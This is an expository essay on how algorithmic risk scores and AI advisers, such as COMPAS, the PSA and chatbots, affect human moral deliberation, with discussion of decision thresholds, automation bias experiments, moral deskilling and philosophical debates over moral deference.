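# Human moral deliberation when AI recommends a decision

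## What moral deliberation is, and how a recommendation enters it

Judges, social workers, military officers and private individuals increasingly have a computer's estimate or advice when they make hard decisions. The tools range from checklists that turn a defendant's record into a score to conversational language models that will discuss almost any personal dilemma. In most of these settings, a person still makes the final decision. Philosophers, lawyers and social scientists disagree about how the advice affects that person's own moral thinking, and about how it should.

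A judge sentencing a nineteen-year-old for robbery has to weigh several reasons. Public safety is a reason for prison, because people his age reoffend more often than older people do. His liberty is a reason against it. Desert, meaning what he deserves for what he did, is a reason for punishment, but for less than a forty-year-old would deserve, since the young are usually less to blame. His age is therefore a reason for both a harsher sentence and a more lenient one. Slobogin and Stevenson (2018), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth*, warn that sentencing authorities who rely on a risk score (a number or category estimating how likely a person is to reoffend, miss court or come to harm) may never weigh these two effects against each other. The score counts youth only as a reason for a harsher sentence, and a judge who sees just the total cannot tell how much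 of it is due to youth.

Bail hearings, where a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, can involve a narrower conflict. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, describes bail judges who by law can consider only the risk that the defendant will flee or be rearrested. These judges cannot consider what the defendant deserves, but public safety still conflicts with the liberty of someone no court has convicted.

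### Deliberation and its signs

Moral deliberation means weighing competing moral considerations, alone or with others, before deciding what to do. In *Moral Reasoning* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003), Henry Richardson describes such reasoning as active, explicit thinking in which a person, guided by her own assessment of her reasons, tries to reach a well-supported answer to a well-defined question. His running example is a student in occupied Paris who asked Jean-Paul Sartre whether to stay with his mother, who would otherwise be alone, or leave to join the Free French.

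"Weighing" is a loose metaphor for moral deliberation. The philosopher W. D. Ross thought that we have many duties that can override one another, and he saw no general rules for ranking them. John Rawls held that people may revise either a principle or their judgment about a particular case in light of the other, so someone can finish deliberating with different considerations from those they started with.

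Some decisions, such as a driver's in an emergency, should be made without deliberation. When people do deliberate, they often do it badly. Richardson cites experiments in which people could give no reasons for their moral intuitions, and others in which even professional philosophers made errors such as judging cases differently when the order changed. A judge who has a risk score should therefore be compared with an ordinary judge who doesn't.

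Nobody can observe deliberation directly, so it has to be inferred from what people do. People who deliberate exchange reasons as well as conclusions. They consider alternatives besides accepting or rejecting the tool's proposal, such as release with a curfew. When they override a recommendation, they follow a principle that they would also apply to the next case. For example, a judge who discounts every high score that is mostly due to age is acting on a view about youth, but overrides that follow no pattern may only reflect the judge's mood. People who deliberate are also more likely to change their minds after hearing a good argument than a poor one.

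Any one of these signs can mislead. Stated reasons, in particular, may have little to do with the decision. Judges setting bail claim to consider many factors, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study in which judges appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. They also cite a later experiment in which a two-factor rule was the best fit for 75.5% of the participants.

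### Predictions, recommendations and verdicts

A prediction estimates a fact, such as a man's 20% chance of being arrested again before trial. A recommendation names a preferred action, such as detaining him. A moral verdict states what is right or wrong, for example that detaining him would be unjust. A prediction yields a recommendation only when someone adds value weights, which set how much each competing aim, such as safety or liberty, counts in the decision. The tools now in use differ in how much of this they show the user.

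COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial assessment that the company Northpointe, now Equivant, first developed in 1998. In the Loomis case of 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed sentencing judges to consult it, with warnings attached. Users see the results as a bar chart. A specimen report, Northpointe's *COMPAS Risk Assessment*, has bars running from 1 to 10 for violence, recidivism (reoffending), failure to appear in court and non-compliance, and many more for needs such as substance abuse and unstable housing. Each score ranks the person, in tenths, against a comparison group of offenders that the agency selects, so someone with a 4 looks less risky than about 60% of that group. According to Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), 1 to 4 is low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The scores are not probabilities, and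 Northpointe cautions that a low rank in a very violent comparison group need not mean a low risk.

Finding out how often people at each risk level are rearrested requires following them up. New York State's Division of Criminal Justice Services (DCJS) did this for people on probation and found rearrest rates of 16.9% for low-risk cases, 32.7% for medium and 53.8% for high. A judge who takes "high risk" to mean "will probably be rearrested" is therefore only just right, and about two in three people labeled medium risk had no new arrest. The New York version also went beyond prediction by attaching "recommended" levels of supervision to its scores.

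The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a shorter tool for decisions before trial. It is published by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), an initiative that promotes changes in pretrial practice. APPR's *How the PSA Works* sets out nine factors, which cover the defendant's age, the current charge, any pending charge, earlier convictions, missed court dates and past incarceration. Points for these factors produce two scores from 1 to 6, one for failing to appear in court and one for a new arrest, and a flag for a raised risk of a violent arrest. Being 22 or younger adds as many points to the new-arrest score as having three or more earlier violent convictions.

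The PSA alone makes no recommendation. Each jurisdiction writes its own Release Conditions Matrix, a grid that matches every pair of scores with a "presumptive" level of release, from no conditions up to regular monitoring. APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* rejects the word "recommendations" for these levels and calls them a starting point, which judges may depart from when they know more about the case. APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) adds that the grid should never include detention or money bail. But a presumptive level names a preferred action, so it is still a recommendation. Local practice has also gone further than APPR advises. In one court that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss, the options were release on a signature, a small cash bail or a large one, and researchers found that the PSA's recommendations were unnecessarily harsh in imposing cash bail.

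Much of what goes into such a grid is moral judgment rather than forecasting. A person with no record who faces a first-degree violent charge will score very low on the PSA, but many jurisdictions tell judges to consider a stricter level for such people regardless of the score, because of how grave they consider the charge. The wording of the report is also a choice. APPR wants reports to state the likelihood of success, so a judge reads of a 90% chance of success rather than a 10% chance of failure.

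A chatbot's answers aren't limited to a fixed scale or grid. Sartre's student could ask one today and get an estimate of his chances of reaching England, a recommendation to stay, a verdict that leaving would be wrong, or all three with reasons. He could also argue with the chatbot, which he couldn't do with a bar chart. This is one reason findings about risk scores can't be assumed to apply to chatbots.

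Evidence from Kentucky suggests that adding a recommendation to a risk prediction can change judges' decisions. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received explicit recommendations in some cases but not in others. In marginal cases, lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40%, an effect separate from that of the prediction. Albright's explanation is that judges risk less by making a mistake when a recommendation lets them share the blame. If that is right, the recommendations may have changed judges' decisions without changing their view of the defendant or of what justice required.

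### The value judgment inside a threshold

Suppose that a judge must either release or detain a defendant before trial. Let p be the probability that he commits a new offence if he goes free, H the harm of that offence, and L the harm of detaining him. Release has an expected harm of p × H. Detention has a certain harm of L and, to keep things simple, prevents the offence altogether. Detention is then the less harmful choice when

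p × H > L, or equivalently p > L/H.

The decision threshold, the level of predicted risk above which the judge detains, is L/H.

Anyone who knows the threshold can work out the values behind it. If a county sets its tool to recommend detention once the risk reaches 20%, L/H is one fifth, so the county has treated a new offence as five times as bad as a detention. Counting people gives the same answer. Detaining 100 defendants who each have a 20% risk prevents about 20 offences, and the harm prevented equals the harm of the 100 detentions only if one offence is as bad as five detentions.

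If a defendant's risk is 25%, the tool recommends detention. A judge with a threshold of 30%, who regards a new offence as about 3.3 times as bad as detention, would release him. With L set at 1, the expected harm of release is 1.25 on the county's values and about 0.83 on the judge's. The judge and the county agree on every fact in the file, and a more accurate prediction would lead them to the same decision only if it moved the estimate below 20% or above 30%.

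Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore call the choice of threshold "a normative rather than an empirical matter". They ask whether violent crimes should have a lower threshold. Someone who says yes is assuming a larger H, which makes L/H smaller. The same reasoning applies to the labels "low" and "high", which also need a cut-off. The choice is harder still because different measures of fairness between groups usually cannot all be satisfied at once.

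The nineteen-year-old's youth raises p in the formula, and it may also raise L if jail does more damage to a young person. But the formula has no term for desert, so a judge who thinks him less blameworthy must account for that separately. The formula also presupposes that the harm of an offence and the harm of lost liberty lie on one scale before anyone decides. Richardson calls such options deliberatively commensurable and argues that people can choose rationally without that assumption. A judge may release someone without having a ratio in mind, and the 3.3 may be only an observer's summary of what she did.

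### Why agreement does not show deference

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice without checking it enough, even when other evidence contradicts it. For example, a judge might detain a defendant because of a high risk score, even though the file clearly shows that a clerk entered another man's convictions. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject advice because it comes from an algorithm, as when a judge dismisses an estimate that she would have accepted from a probation officer.

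Moral deference is adopting a moral view because someone or something said so, rather than because one sees the reasons for it. Matheson (2017), in *What's Wrong with Moral Deference?*, gives the example of a historian who learns at a party that an ethicist thinks it wrong to eat meat and immediately adopts the belief without asking for arguments. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, distinguishes deference from taking advice that one critically assesses, which hardly anyone objects to. For Hills, a person who understands why something is right can explain it in her own words and reach the right conclusion in a similar case. This offers a rough test of whether a judge has accepted the reasons or only the result.

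A judge who trusts the 25% figure defers to the tool on a matter of fact, as people defer to a botanist on whether a tree is an elm. Detaining someone because the tool recommended it also means adopting the county's five-to-one ratio, perhaps without knowing that there was one.

How often people do what a tool recommends does not show how much they defer to it, because they might have decided the same way without it. If a tool recommends release for 100 defendants, judges who see the recommendation might release 85 of them, while judges who do not see it might release 80. Agreement is then 85%, but the recommendation has added only five releases. To find its effect, researchers need a comparison group without the tool, or the same person's answer before and after seeing the recommendation.

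Studies with such comparisons find much less influence than raw agreement would suggest. In the first randomised field trial of the PSA, with 1,891 cases, judges followed the recommendation 70% of the time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report, however, that these judges' error rates in anticipating reoffending did not differ significantly from those of judges who had no PSA. In a laboratory study that they also review, participants changed their predictions in 7% of cases after seeing algorithmic advice. People may still have deferred in both studies. Error rates could stay the same if some judges moved towards the tool and others moved away, and a person who would have reached the same decision unaided may still have stopped thinking once the recommendation appeared. A changed answer does not establish deference either, because the advice may have supplied a fact or a reason that the person then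 weighed.

### Four views

Critics of machine advice hold that recommendations displace moral judgment. Covaci (2019), writing about moral deference in general, argues that repeated deference replaces deliberation and so leaves people's capacity to deliberate unexercised. Defenders of deference answer that a person is right to follow a machine whose judgment is better than their own. Others want advice to provoke thought through questions and counterarguments and leave the conclusion to the user. A fourth view is that the public and its representatives should settle the trade-offs, including thresholds, before anyone uses the system on a particular case.

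## The case that recommendations crowd out moral judgment

Covaci's worry about lack of exercise has a precedent in the study of work. Sociologists used "deskilling" to describe how machinists' craft lost its value when factories bought automated tools. Moral deskilling is the loss of the ability to make moral judgments through lack of practice. In *The Future of Military Virtue*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor (2013) explains how automation could cause it in soldiers, but little in the argument is specific to war.

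### Skill, practice and occasions

The argument has four premises:

1. Acting well requires moral skill.
2. People acquire moral skill only through repeated practice.
3. Practice requires occasions, meaning situations in which a person has to judge for herself.
4. Automation removes the occasions.

If all four are true, soldiers whose machines do the judging will lose their moral skill, and new recruits will never acquire it.

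Vallor takes the link between virtue and skill from Aristotle. An honest person wants to tell the truth and also knows whom to tell, when, and how much. Virtue takes more than skill, since someone can know what to do and fail to do it, or do it only for money. But a person without skill will go wrong even with good intentions.

Practice means making real decisions, learning from how they turn out, and accepting correction from people who already have the skill. Vallor doubts that anything else is enough, because ethics textbooks and legal briefs on the laws of war don't produce skill by themselves, and a simulation probably lacks the gravity of a real decision.

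Armies often promise to keep a human supervisor who can veto a machine's choices. Vallor answers that supervising exercises a much narrower set of skills than deciding does. Some systems leave only a fraction of a second for the veto, and one person may have to watch dozens or hundreds of drones. It is also unclear where good supervisors would come from, because they need "expertise in making decisions of the very same or a similar kind", and nobody acquires that in a profession where machines make those decisions. Only the first supervisors could draw on experience from before machines made them.

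Vallor thinks that something important would be lost even if machines chose better than soldiers do. People mourn the decline of handicrafts even when factories make equally good products, because they value the skill itself too, and Vallor values moral skill far more highly than craft skill. Moral skill also has benefits that a count of casualties leaves out. Enemies who regard each other as honourable professionals sometimes hold back, and civilians find it easier to welcome home soldiers who they believe fought decently. Rules of engagement are also of little use if no one in the chain of command can apply them well.

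Most of this concerns weapons that select their own targets, whereas a bail judge still makes every decision. One of Vallor's examples is closer to the judge's position. Researchers at West Point, the US Military Academy, developed an algorithm that ranks members of a terrorist network as targets and tends to put mid-level lieutenants above their commanders. Vallor imagines officers relying on such software to choose a target and to decide whether killing or capturing him is more ethical, and asks what moral skills those officers would still need.

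But an officer who receives a ranking, like a judge who receives a risk score, has as many decisions to make as before. They lose practice only if receiving an answer stops them from working one out for themselves. The argument needs this psychological assumption to apply to recommendations, and Vallor appeals to automation bias to support it. Vallor also accepts that whether a given technology deskills anyone depends on the context of use and is an empirical question.

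### Decisions that citizens cannot follow

The philosopher John Danaher is concerned more with the people subject to a decision than with the person making it. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, he uses "algocracy" to mean a system of government in which algorithms collect and organise the data behind official decisions, and so limit what people within the system can do. He argues that public decision-making is legitimate only if people can take part in it and understand it, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens this legitimacy by reducing the scope for both.

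Danaher defends the demand for participation and understanding by pointing out that good outcomes aren't enough. Few people would call a court legitimate if it treated witnesses cruelly, even if doing so made its verdicts more accurate. He doesn't think a fair procedure is enough either, if it clearly leads to bad decisions. Citizens also need more than a rough idea of what a system is for. If a tax agency's software picks someone out for an audit, that person must be able to "scrutinise and critically engage with the factors" that make the software work.

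To illustrate how people lose understanding, Danaher describes Amazon warehouses where software assigns each item to any shelf with space. The system is efficient, and the workers know its purpose, but they can't find anything without the software. Governments could in principle insist on systems that people can follow, but Danaher thinks this would be exceptionally difficult because companies and agencies keep their methods secret, machine learning produces rules that programmers often cannot explain, and each new program interacts with many older ones.

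Danaher concedes that algorithms could help understaffed tax agencies catch evaders, and that careful design might make decisions less prone to officials' unconscious bias. But he doubts that human review can preserve participation, because reviewers can't review a system they don't understand, and if only a few experts understand it, the public ends up deferring to them. One could reply that the public already defers to experts. Danaher regards the present degree of deference as a compromise that societies should escape if they can, and suspects that large datasets will widen the gap between experts and everyone else.

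Danaher fears that if every citizen had a personal AI assistant, people would become "recipients of the wisdom of our AI-assistants, not true agents". In chess played by teams of humans and computers, for example, a top player can be a handicap, because top players are too inclined to second-guess the computer.

The argument depends heavily on how opaque a tool is. Anyone can work out a PSA score by hand, so the PSA poses little threat to understanding, although the public may still have had no part in writing the local grid. A system built by machine learning fits Danaher's description much better. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* argues that opacity undermines legitimacy only by causing violations of the public's rights and of obligations owed to the public. For example, a defendant who cannot find out why he is in jail cannot properly contest his detention. On this account, Danaher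 would have to show that algorithms bring about the same wrongs as secretive officials do.

### What a judge fails to notice

Iris van Domselaar and Isabella Banks, of the University of Amsterdam, see the danger arising earlier in the decision. In *Loss of Judicial Sight?*, which Legal Theory Blog (2026) announced in October, they argue that scholars and official guidelines have paid much attention to judges' discretion but largely overlooked judges' perception. By perception they mean the capacity to notice the important facts of a case and appreciate their value. Perception is more basic than discretion because a judge can't weigh facts she hasn't noticed.

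Suppose the nineteen-year-old robber went back to return the victim's phone. A judge reading the file without a risk score might stop to consider this, but one who had already seen a score of 8 might look for whatever explains the score and overlook the phone. She could then weigh safety, liberty and desert carefully and still misjudge him. Her reasons could be good and her overrides consistent, so an observer looking for signs of deliberation would find them.

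Van Domselaar and Banks develop the argument through three hypothetical cases, each with a different AI tool. They consider how the tools might sharpen a judge's perception, but conclude that the tools are more likely to steer attention away from the particulars of each case, distort what judges see, or entrench judges' existing biases. They expect that if this happened across the judiciary, judges would lose skill, the public would see the courts as less fair, and the law would lose some of its ethical meaning.

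Hypothetical cases can illustrate how AI recommendations might weaken a judge's moral perception, but they can't establish how often this happens. Judges without AI also overlook things, especially when they are tired or have many files to read, and a tool that drew their attention to mitigating facts might help. Vallor proposes a similar tool for soldiers, which would inform them about morally important features of the battlefield. The effect on perception may depend on whether a tool points to facts in the case or reduces them to a number.

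### The experiments on automation bias

Psychologists have studied both overlooking and deferring in simulated cockpits. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who did a flight task with a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions to people who did it without one. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes the design and results in detail.

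Eighty students each completed eight trials of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target and had to press buttons when their aircraft passed a marker on a map or when a gauge went into a red zone. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the map and gauges were always right. The aid was right about 88 of the 100 events. It failed to announce six others, and on the remaining six its recommendation contradicted the instruments.

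An error of omission is failing to act because the aid gave no prompt. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). An error of commission is following a wrong recommendation without checking it, or despite evidence against it. Students with the aid made an average of 3.92 of the six possible commission errors (65%), and nearly a quarter made all six.

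Students who used the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events on average, compared with 83.68 for the others. They gave about eleven more correct responses where the aid was right and about six fewer where it was wrong. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that people make worse decisions with a machine's advice, but much better evidence that they stop checking, which is the claim the critics' argument depends on.

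On average, the students estimated that the aid announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, so a belief that it was nearly perfect does not explain why they stopped checking. Those who said that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds, and for errors of commission the correlation was 0.66. Skitka asked about this only after the task, so some students may have been explaining their mistakes to themselves. But the finding fits Albright's suggestion that bail judges follow recommendations partly because doing so lets them share the blame.

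Skitka then tested some remedies on 144 students. Adding a second crew member to help with monitoring did not change the number of errors, nor did telling students that they must verify the aid's directives or displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. Teaching students about the two kinds of error reduced commission errors to an average of 2.59, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but had no effect on omissions. People can apparently learn to distrust a recommendation more easily than they can learn to look for problems the aid hasn't flagged.

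### Attention, trust and expertise

The best-known explanation of these errors is that people's attention is elsewhere. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed research on automation bias and on complacency, meaning poor monitoring of an automated system. Complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Someone with a reliable aid attends to the other tasks, so she misses problems the aid hasn't flagged and evidence against a bad recommendation.

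Some people see the contrary evidence and follow the machine anyway, so inattention can't explain every case. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, call this strong automation bias. They regard the weak form, in which a person never consults readily available evidence, as a kind of negligence, like a judge not opening the file. The strong form is a kind of deference, as when a judge sees that the convictions belong to another man but still follows the recommendation to detain the defendant. In their view, this deference interferes with the judge's autonomy and with her duty to exercise her own judgment when the stakes are high.

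Automation bias can also occur when attention isn't divided. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a review that found it among people with only one task, such as looking for cancer in medical images. They also cite a finding from Parasuraman and Manzey that bears directly on the difference between predictions and recommendations: the bias tends to be stronger when an aid recommends a specific action than when it only supports a person's analysis.

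Recent reviews confirm that automation bias exists but do not settle how large it is. Romeo and Conti's *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (2025) reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants. It found that explaining an AI system's output may make the system more acceptable to users but often fails to improve their decisions, and that people who put more effort into verifying recommendations are less likely to accept bad ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the size and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

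The results also depend on who takes part in the experiments. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers, who earned more by working quickly and had no stake in tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence for the bias was much weaker when experts did a task from their own job, as they did in all four studies that found no bias. In an experiment reported in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a sample from the US Military Academy was less prone to automation bias than the general public. So the 65% error rate among Skitka's students should not be read as an estimate for judges or officers.

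### Objections

Skitka could tell when a student had made a mistake because the gauges in the simulator were always right. Jovchevski and colleagues treat contrary evidence as part of the concept of automation bias, but no instrument could give a judge evidence against a county's view that a new offence is five times as bad as a detention. The cockpit experiments therefore can't show that people give up their values when a machine recommends something. People may well hold on to a moral conviction more firmly than to their reading of a dial.

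Critics of machine advice can answer that much of a moral decision consists of factual questions with right answers, such as whether the convictions in a file belong to this defendant and whether he returned the phone. Errors of omission resemble the loss of perception that van Domselaar and Banks describe. People might also be more likely to defer when weighing values, because they have no gauge to check the advice against. Romeo and Conti report from an earlier review that people are more likely to trust a system unduly when its output is hard to verify, and a value judgment is harder to verify than an altitude. This greater deference is still a conjecture, and only studies of people making moral choices can test it.

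The same objection is sometimes a reason for keeping people in charge. Cummings writes in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that full automation is often best for tasks that require no flexibility, but sentencing plainly requires some. Yet a good reason for leaving a decision to a person doesn't guarantee that the person will think about it.

Some may object that judges have long used precedents and sentencing guidelines, and doctors have long had codes of ethics, without ceasing to think about right and wrong. Vallor acknowledges that such fears have a poor record. In the 1920s some people worried that the telephone would unravel our capacity for moral interaction. Vallor also agrees that computers aren't the only possible cause of moral deskilling, since an army can discourage moral reasoning with legalistic templates and decision trees. But this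 weakens the objection, because it suggests that some of the older aids may have done harm too. In *Tools of war and virtue*, Hovd goes further and looks for the source of deskilling in the structure of military institutions.

Older aids also differ from one another. A judge who follows a precedent has to explain why the earlier case is like the present one, and she can dispute the earlier judge's reasons. A COMPAS bar chart gives her no reasons to dispute. The PSA's grid is much more like sentencing guidelines, so anyone who thinks guidelines left moral judgment intact has reason not to worry about the grid. Chatbots give reasons, but the user may not know whether those reasons influenced the answer.

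New technology may also change the occasions for moral judgment without removing them. Rebera and Wood (2025) argue that martial virtues still play a crucial role in ethical decisions, and cite the moral performance of drone pilots in Ukraine. This is a fair reply to the claim that distance from the battlefield ends moral choice. It is a weaker reply to Vallor's main concern, because a pilot who chooses what to hit still gets the practice that an automated target list might take away.

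Finally, automation might free people for harder cases. Vallor accepts that computers have relieved many office workers of filing and copying and given them more demanding work. A judge who could decide clear cases quickly would have more time for the nineteen-year-old. But the court might give her more cases instead, and new judges may learn the skills for hard cases by deciding clear ones. Vallor's *AI and the Automation of Wisdom* (2017) adds that technical, political and economic conditions may well disrupt the past pattern of automation eventually creating richer kinds of work. In the cockpit experiment, students with the aid steered no better than those without it and found the session just as difficult.

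Vallor favors automating only where human judgment is consistently and gravely inadequate, and preserving plenty of opportunities to practice judgment elsewhere. For bail, this might mean letting software estimate the risk, since formulas predict better than experts in some fields, as Danaher acknowledges. The judge would still have to decide how much risk justifies detention.

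## The case for deferring to a machine that judges better

Defenders of deference ask why Vallor would leave the decision threshold to the judge. If software came to choose the threshold better than the judge does, a judge who cared about the people in front of her would seem to have good reason to follow it. In *Moral Deference*, the philosopher David Enoch argues that people must, other things being equal, minimise their risk of doing wrong. Deferring to a moral expert sometimes lowers that risk, so it can be admirable and even morally required.

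Human moral judgment has plenty of room for improvement. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) point out in *The Artificial Moral Advisor* that people miss relevant facts, stray from principles they sincerely hold, and fail to act on judgments they have already made. In the 1990s, plague outbreaks in Zaire and India led to military quarantines, but HIV, tuberculosis and malaria did not, even though they caused more illness and death. In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021) propose using AI to correct for ignorance, confusion and bias, and use the allocation of donor kidneys as their test case.

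People, even professional philosophers, are also inconsistent, and two judges may disagree about the same file. Software that gives the same answer to the same facts removes this variation, but it isn't necessarily accurate. A program that always recommended detention would be consistent but often wrong.

### The numbers for a yes-or-no question

Suppose that a question has a right answer, yes or no. An adviser finds it 90% of the time and a person 75% of the time, and their errors are independent, so neither is more likely to be wrong when the other is. In 1,000 cases, the results would be:

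| | Adviser right | Adviser wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 675 | 75 |
| Person wrong | 225 | 25 |

The person and the adviser disagree in 300 of the 1,000 cases, and the adviser is right in 225 of those, or 75%. A person who always follows the adviser gets 900 answers right, compared with 750 for one who never does.

She could beat 900 by overriding the adviser only when it is wrong, but she would have to pick out those 75 cases from the 300. If she finds 45 of them (60%) and also overrides 45 of the 225 correct recommendations (20%), she is back at 900. When the two disagree, her overrides help only if she catches the adviser's mistakes at more than three times the rate at which she rejects its correct recommendations. A judge may manage this when she knows something that the adviser doesn't, such as that the young robber went back to return the phone. Her confidence is a useful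 guide only if she tends to feel surer when she is right.

If a person is right in 75% of 1,000 cases and the adviser is right in 90%, following the adviser every time adds 150 right answers, however much their mistakes overlap. If the person made every mistake the adviser makes, plus others of her own, the two would disagree in 150 cases and the adviser would be right in all of them. If they never made a mistake in the same case, they would disagree in 350 and the adviser would be right in 250 of those, or about 71%.

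Two other assumptions matter more. One is that the adviser is equally accurate for everyone. The 90% is an average, and an adviser could reach it while being right in only 60% of cases involving teenagers. The other is that all mistakes are equally bad. Suppose the adviser's 100 mistakes all led to offences that detention would have prevented, while the person's 250 mistakes were all needless detentions. If one offence is as bad as five detentions, as the county with the 20% threshold believes, the adviser's mistakes do twice as much harm.

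Above all, the sum works only if people agree on what counts as right. A court can check whether the people it releases are rearrested, but no follow-up data can show whether five to one was the right ratio. Someone who favours ten to one would score the same adviser differently from someone who favours three to one. Moral questions may still have right answers, and Enoch's argument requires that they do, but nobody can establish just by counting that an adviser answers 90% of them correctly.

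### An adviser that works from the user's own values

Giubilini and Savulescu avoid much of this difficulty by judging the adviser against the user's own values. Their proposal, which develops an earlier one by Savulescu and Maslen, is software that takes a person's moral criteria, gathers the relevant facts and finds the option that best meets those criteria. Someone who cares about the environment would learn which bin to put a cup in. A health official facing an epidemic would learn which of the policies least damaging to privacy and autonomy was most effective.

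This adviser is modeled on the "ideal observer" of the philosopher Roderick Firth, who thought that the meaning of a moral statement depends on how an imaginary spectator would react. Firth's spectator knows every non-moral fact, can picture all of them at once, has no stake in the matter, feels no passion, judges consistently and is otherwise a normal person. The software would share the spectator's consistency and lack of passion. But a utilitarian and a Catholic could ask the software the same question and get different answers, whereas Firth's spectator would give them the same one.

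Many people can't state their values precisely, so the software would ask them what they consider right in various situations and infer rules from their answers. The results would sometimes surprise them. If the software advised a utilitarian to give half her income to charity, she might decide to give a third, or conclude that utilitarianism is too demanding. She would then be deliberating rather than deferring, and some later designs make this kind of Socratic questioning the adviser's main function.

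An adviser that faithfully applies its user's values would work equally well for a psychopath. Giubilini and Savulescu therefore propose "moral filters", set with the help of a pool of moral experts, to stop the software from recommending acts such as killing or theft. Someone would have to choose these experts. Giubilini and Savulescu accept that the filters would make the software unreliable in the rare cases where killing is justified, but such cases are not rare for the officers in Vallor's example.

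The proposal suits private choices better than official ones. If the software applied a bail judge's own ratio of 3.3 to one, its advice would be right by her standards but wrong by the county's. The defendant and any future victim, who bear the consequences, might accept neither set of standards.

### What might be wrong with Google Morals

In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2012) imagines a phone app that answers moral questions the way a map app gives directions. Like many people, he is happy to depend on the map app but not the moral one, and he looks for a reason for this difference that would hold even if everyone knew the moral app was reliable.

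His unease depends on what the user defers on. He sees little wrong with relying on someone else for the facts behind a moral question, such as whether an animal can suffer. He is more troubled when people let someone else apply their values, and most troubled when they adopt a value they didn't hold before. In the bail example, the 25% risk is a fact, and the county's five-to-one ratio may be a value new to the judge. Software that applied the judge's own ratio would fall in between, because it would do her weighing for her.

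Hills attributes the unease to a lack of moral understanding. Howell agrees that a bare answer rarely brings understanding. A user who learns from the app that it is wrong to hurt animals that can't reason may have no idea what to think about animals that have no concept of themselves. But Howell doubts that the lack of understanding fully explains the unease. He imagines Sam, who has written one excellent dissertation defending utilitarianism and another attacking it, and who asks the app which view is true. Sam can then explain his position as well as anybody, but his deference still seems a defect. Howell also imagines Ursula, who reliably does and feels the right thing but is bad at explaining why. He finds her admirable even though she lacks understanding in Hills's sense.

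Howell concludes that the problem lies in the person's character. A generous person wants to give, feels good about giving and believes that she should. Someone who gives because the app told him to shows that he wants to do right and knows how to find out what that is, which is a virtue. But his generosity, if he has any, plays no part in his giving.

Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, argues that relying on others is no more of a problem in morality than elsewhere. A journalist is leaving for a dangerous region and can't decide whether evading her family's questions would amount to lying, so she asks a friend whose judgment she trusts. Few people would object. The friend may be less biased, or better at telling when an evasion becomes a lie, as an experienced doctor is better at reading X-rays. Sliwa thinks that critics have drawn the wrong lesson from odder examples. In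 one, a man sees a child drowning, can't decide whether saving her is worth ruining his new suit, and phones a friend to ask. He disturbs people because he didn't already know the answer, but given that he didn't, it was better for the child that he called.

### When someone else bears the cost

The man's moral development matters much less to the drowning child than whether he gets into the water. Similarly, if the judge in the table decides all 1,000 cases herself to exercise her own understanding, she makes 150 more mistakes than she would by deferring. Each mistake either keeps someone in jail who should be free or releases someone who should have been detained.

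Despite his objection, Howell accepts that people should almost always defer when they can't learn a moral truth in another way without a substantial burden, because otherwise they are likely to do something wrong. He still thinks it would have been better if they hadn't needed to defer. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) similarly argues, in reply to Hills, that even if relying on testimony is less than ideal, it does not follow that people should disregard testimony they know to be reliable.

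However, the defendant does have an interest in the judge understanding why he should be detained, since he can't properly contest a detention that she can't explain. The judge also needs that understanding to notice when a case differs from those in which the adviser has proved reliable. These are good reasons for her to ask the adviser for an explanation, but they don't justify ignoring a better judgment because it came without one.

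Jovchevski and colleagues object that deference can interfere with a judge's autonomy. Howell doubts that it must, since a person can freely choose to defer and remains free to act on the machine's answer or not. A stronger objection is that judges have taken on a duty to judge. Howell observes that a surgeon who arrives with a textbook isn't much of a surgeon, even if he uses it flawlessly. But a patient would be safer with him than with a surgeon who misremembers the book.

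Susienka objects in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that someone facing life in prison deserves a decision from a person who appreciates what it means for his particular life. Handing the decision to a machine denies him this respect, even if human experts agree with the result. This objection is harder to answer with the test, because the defendant himself suffers the wrong. But it applies mainly to outsourcing the decision. A judge may still bear the decision's weight if she considers what jail would do to the defendant, follows the machine's advice because she has good evidence that it is more reliable, and tells him the decision herself. Some defendants would also prefer the more accurate decision, whoever or whatever made it.

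### Finding the better judge

*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* offers a simpler explanation of the unease: moral deference looks suspicious because it resembles deferring to an equal, which is odd in any subject. If so, people would have no reason to feel uneasy about deferring to a machine they had good grounds to consider a better judge, though it is hard to see how they could get those grounds.

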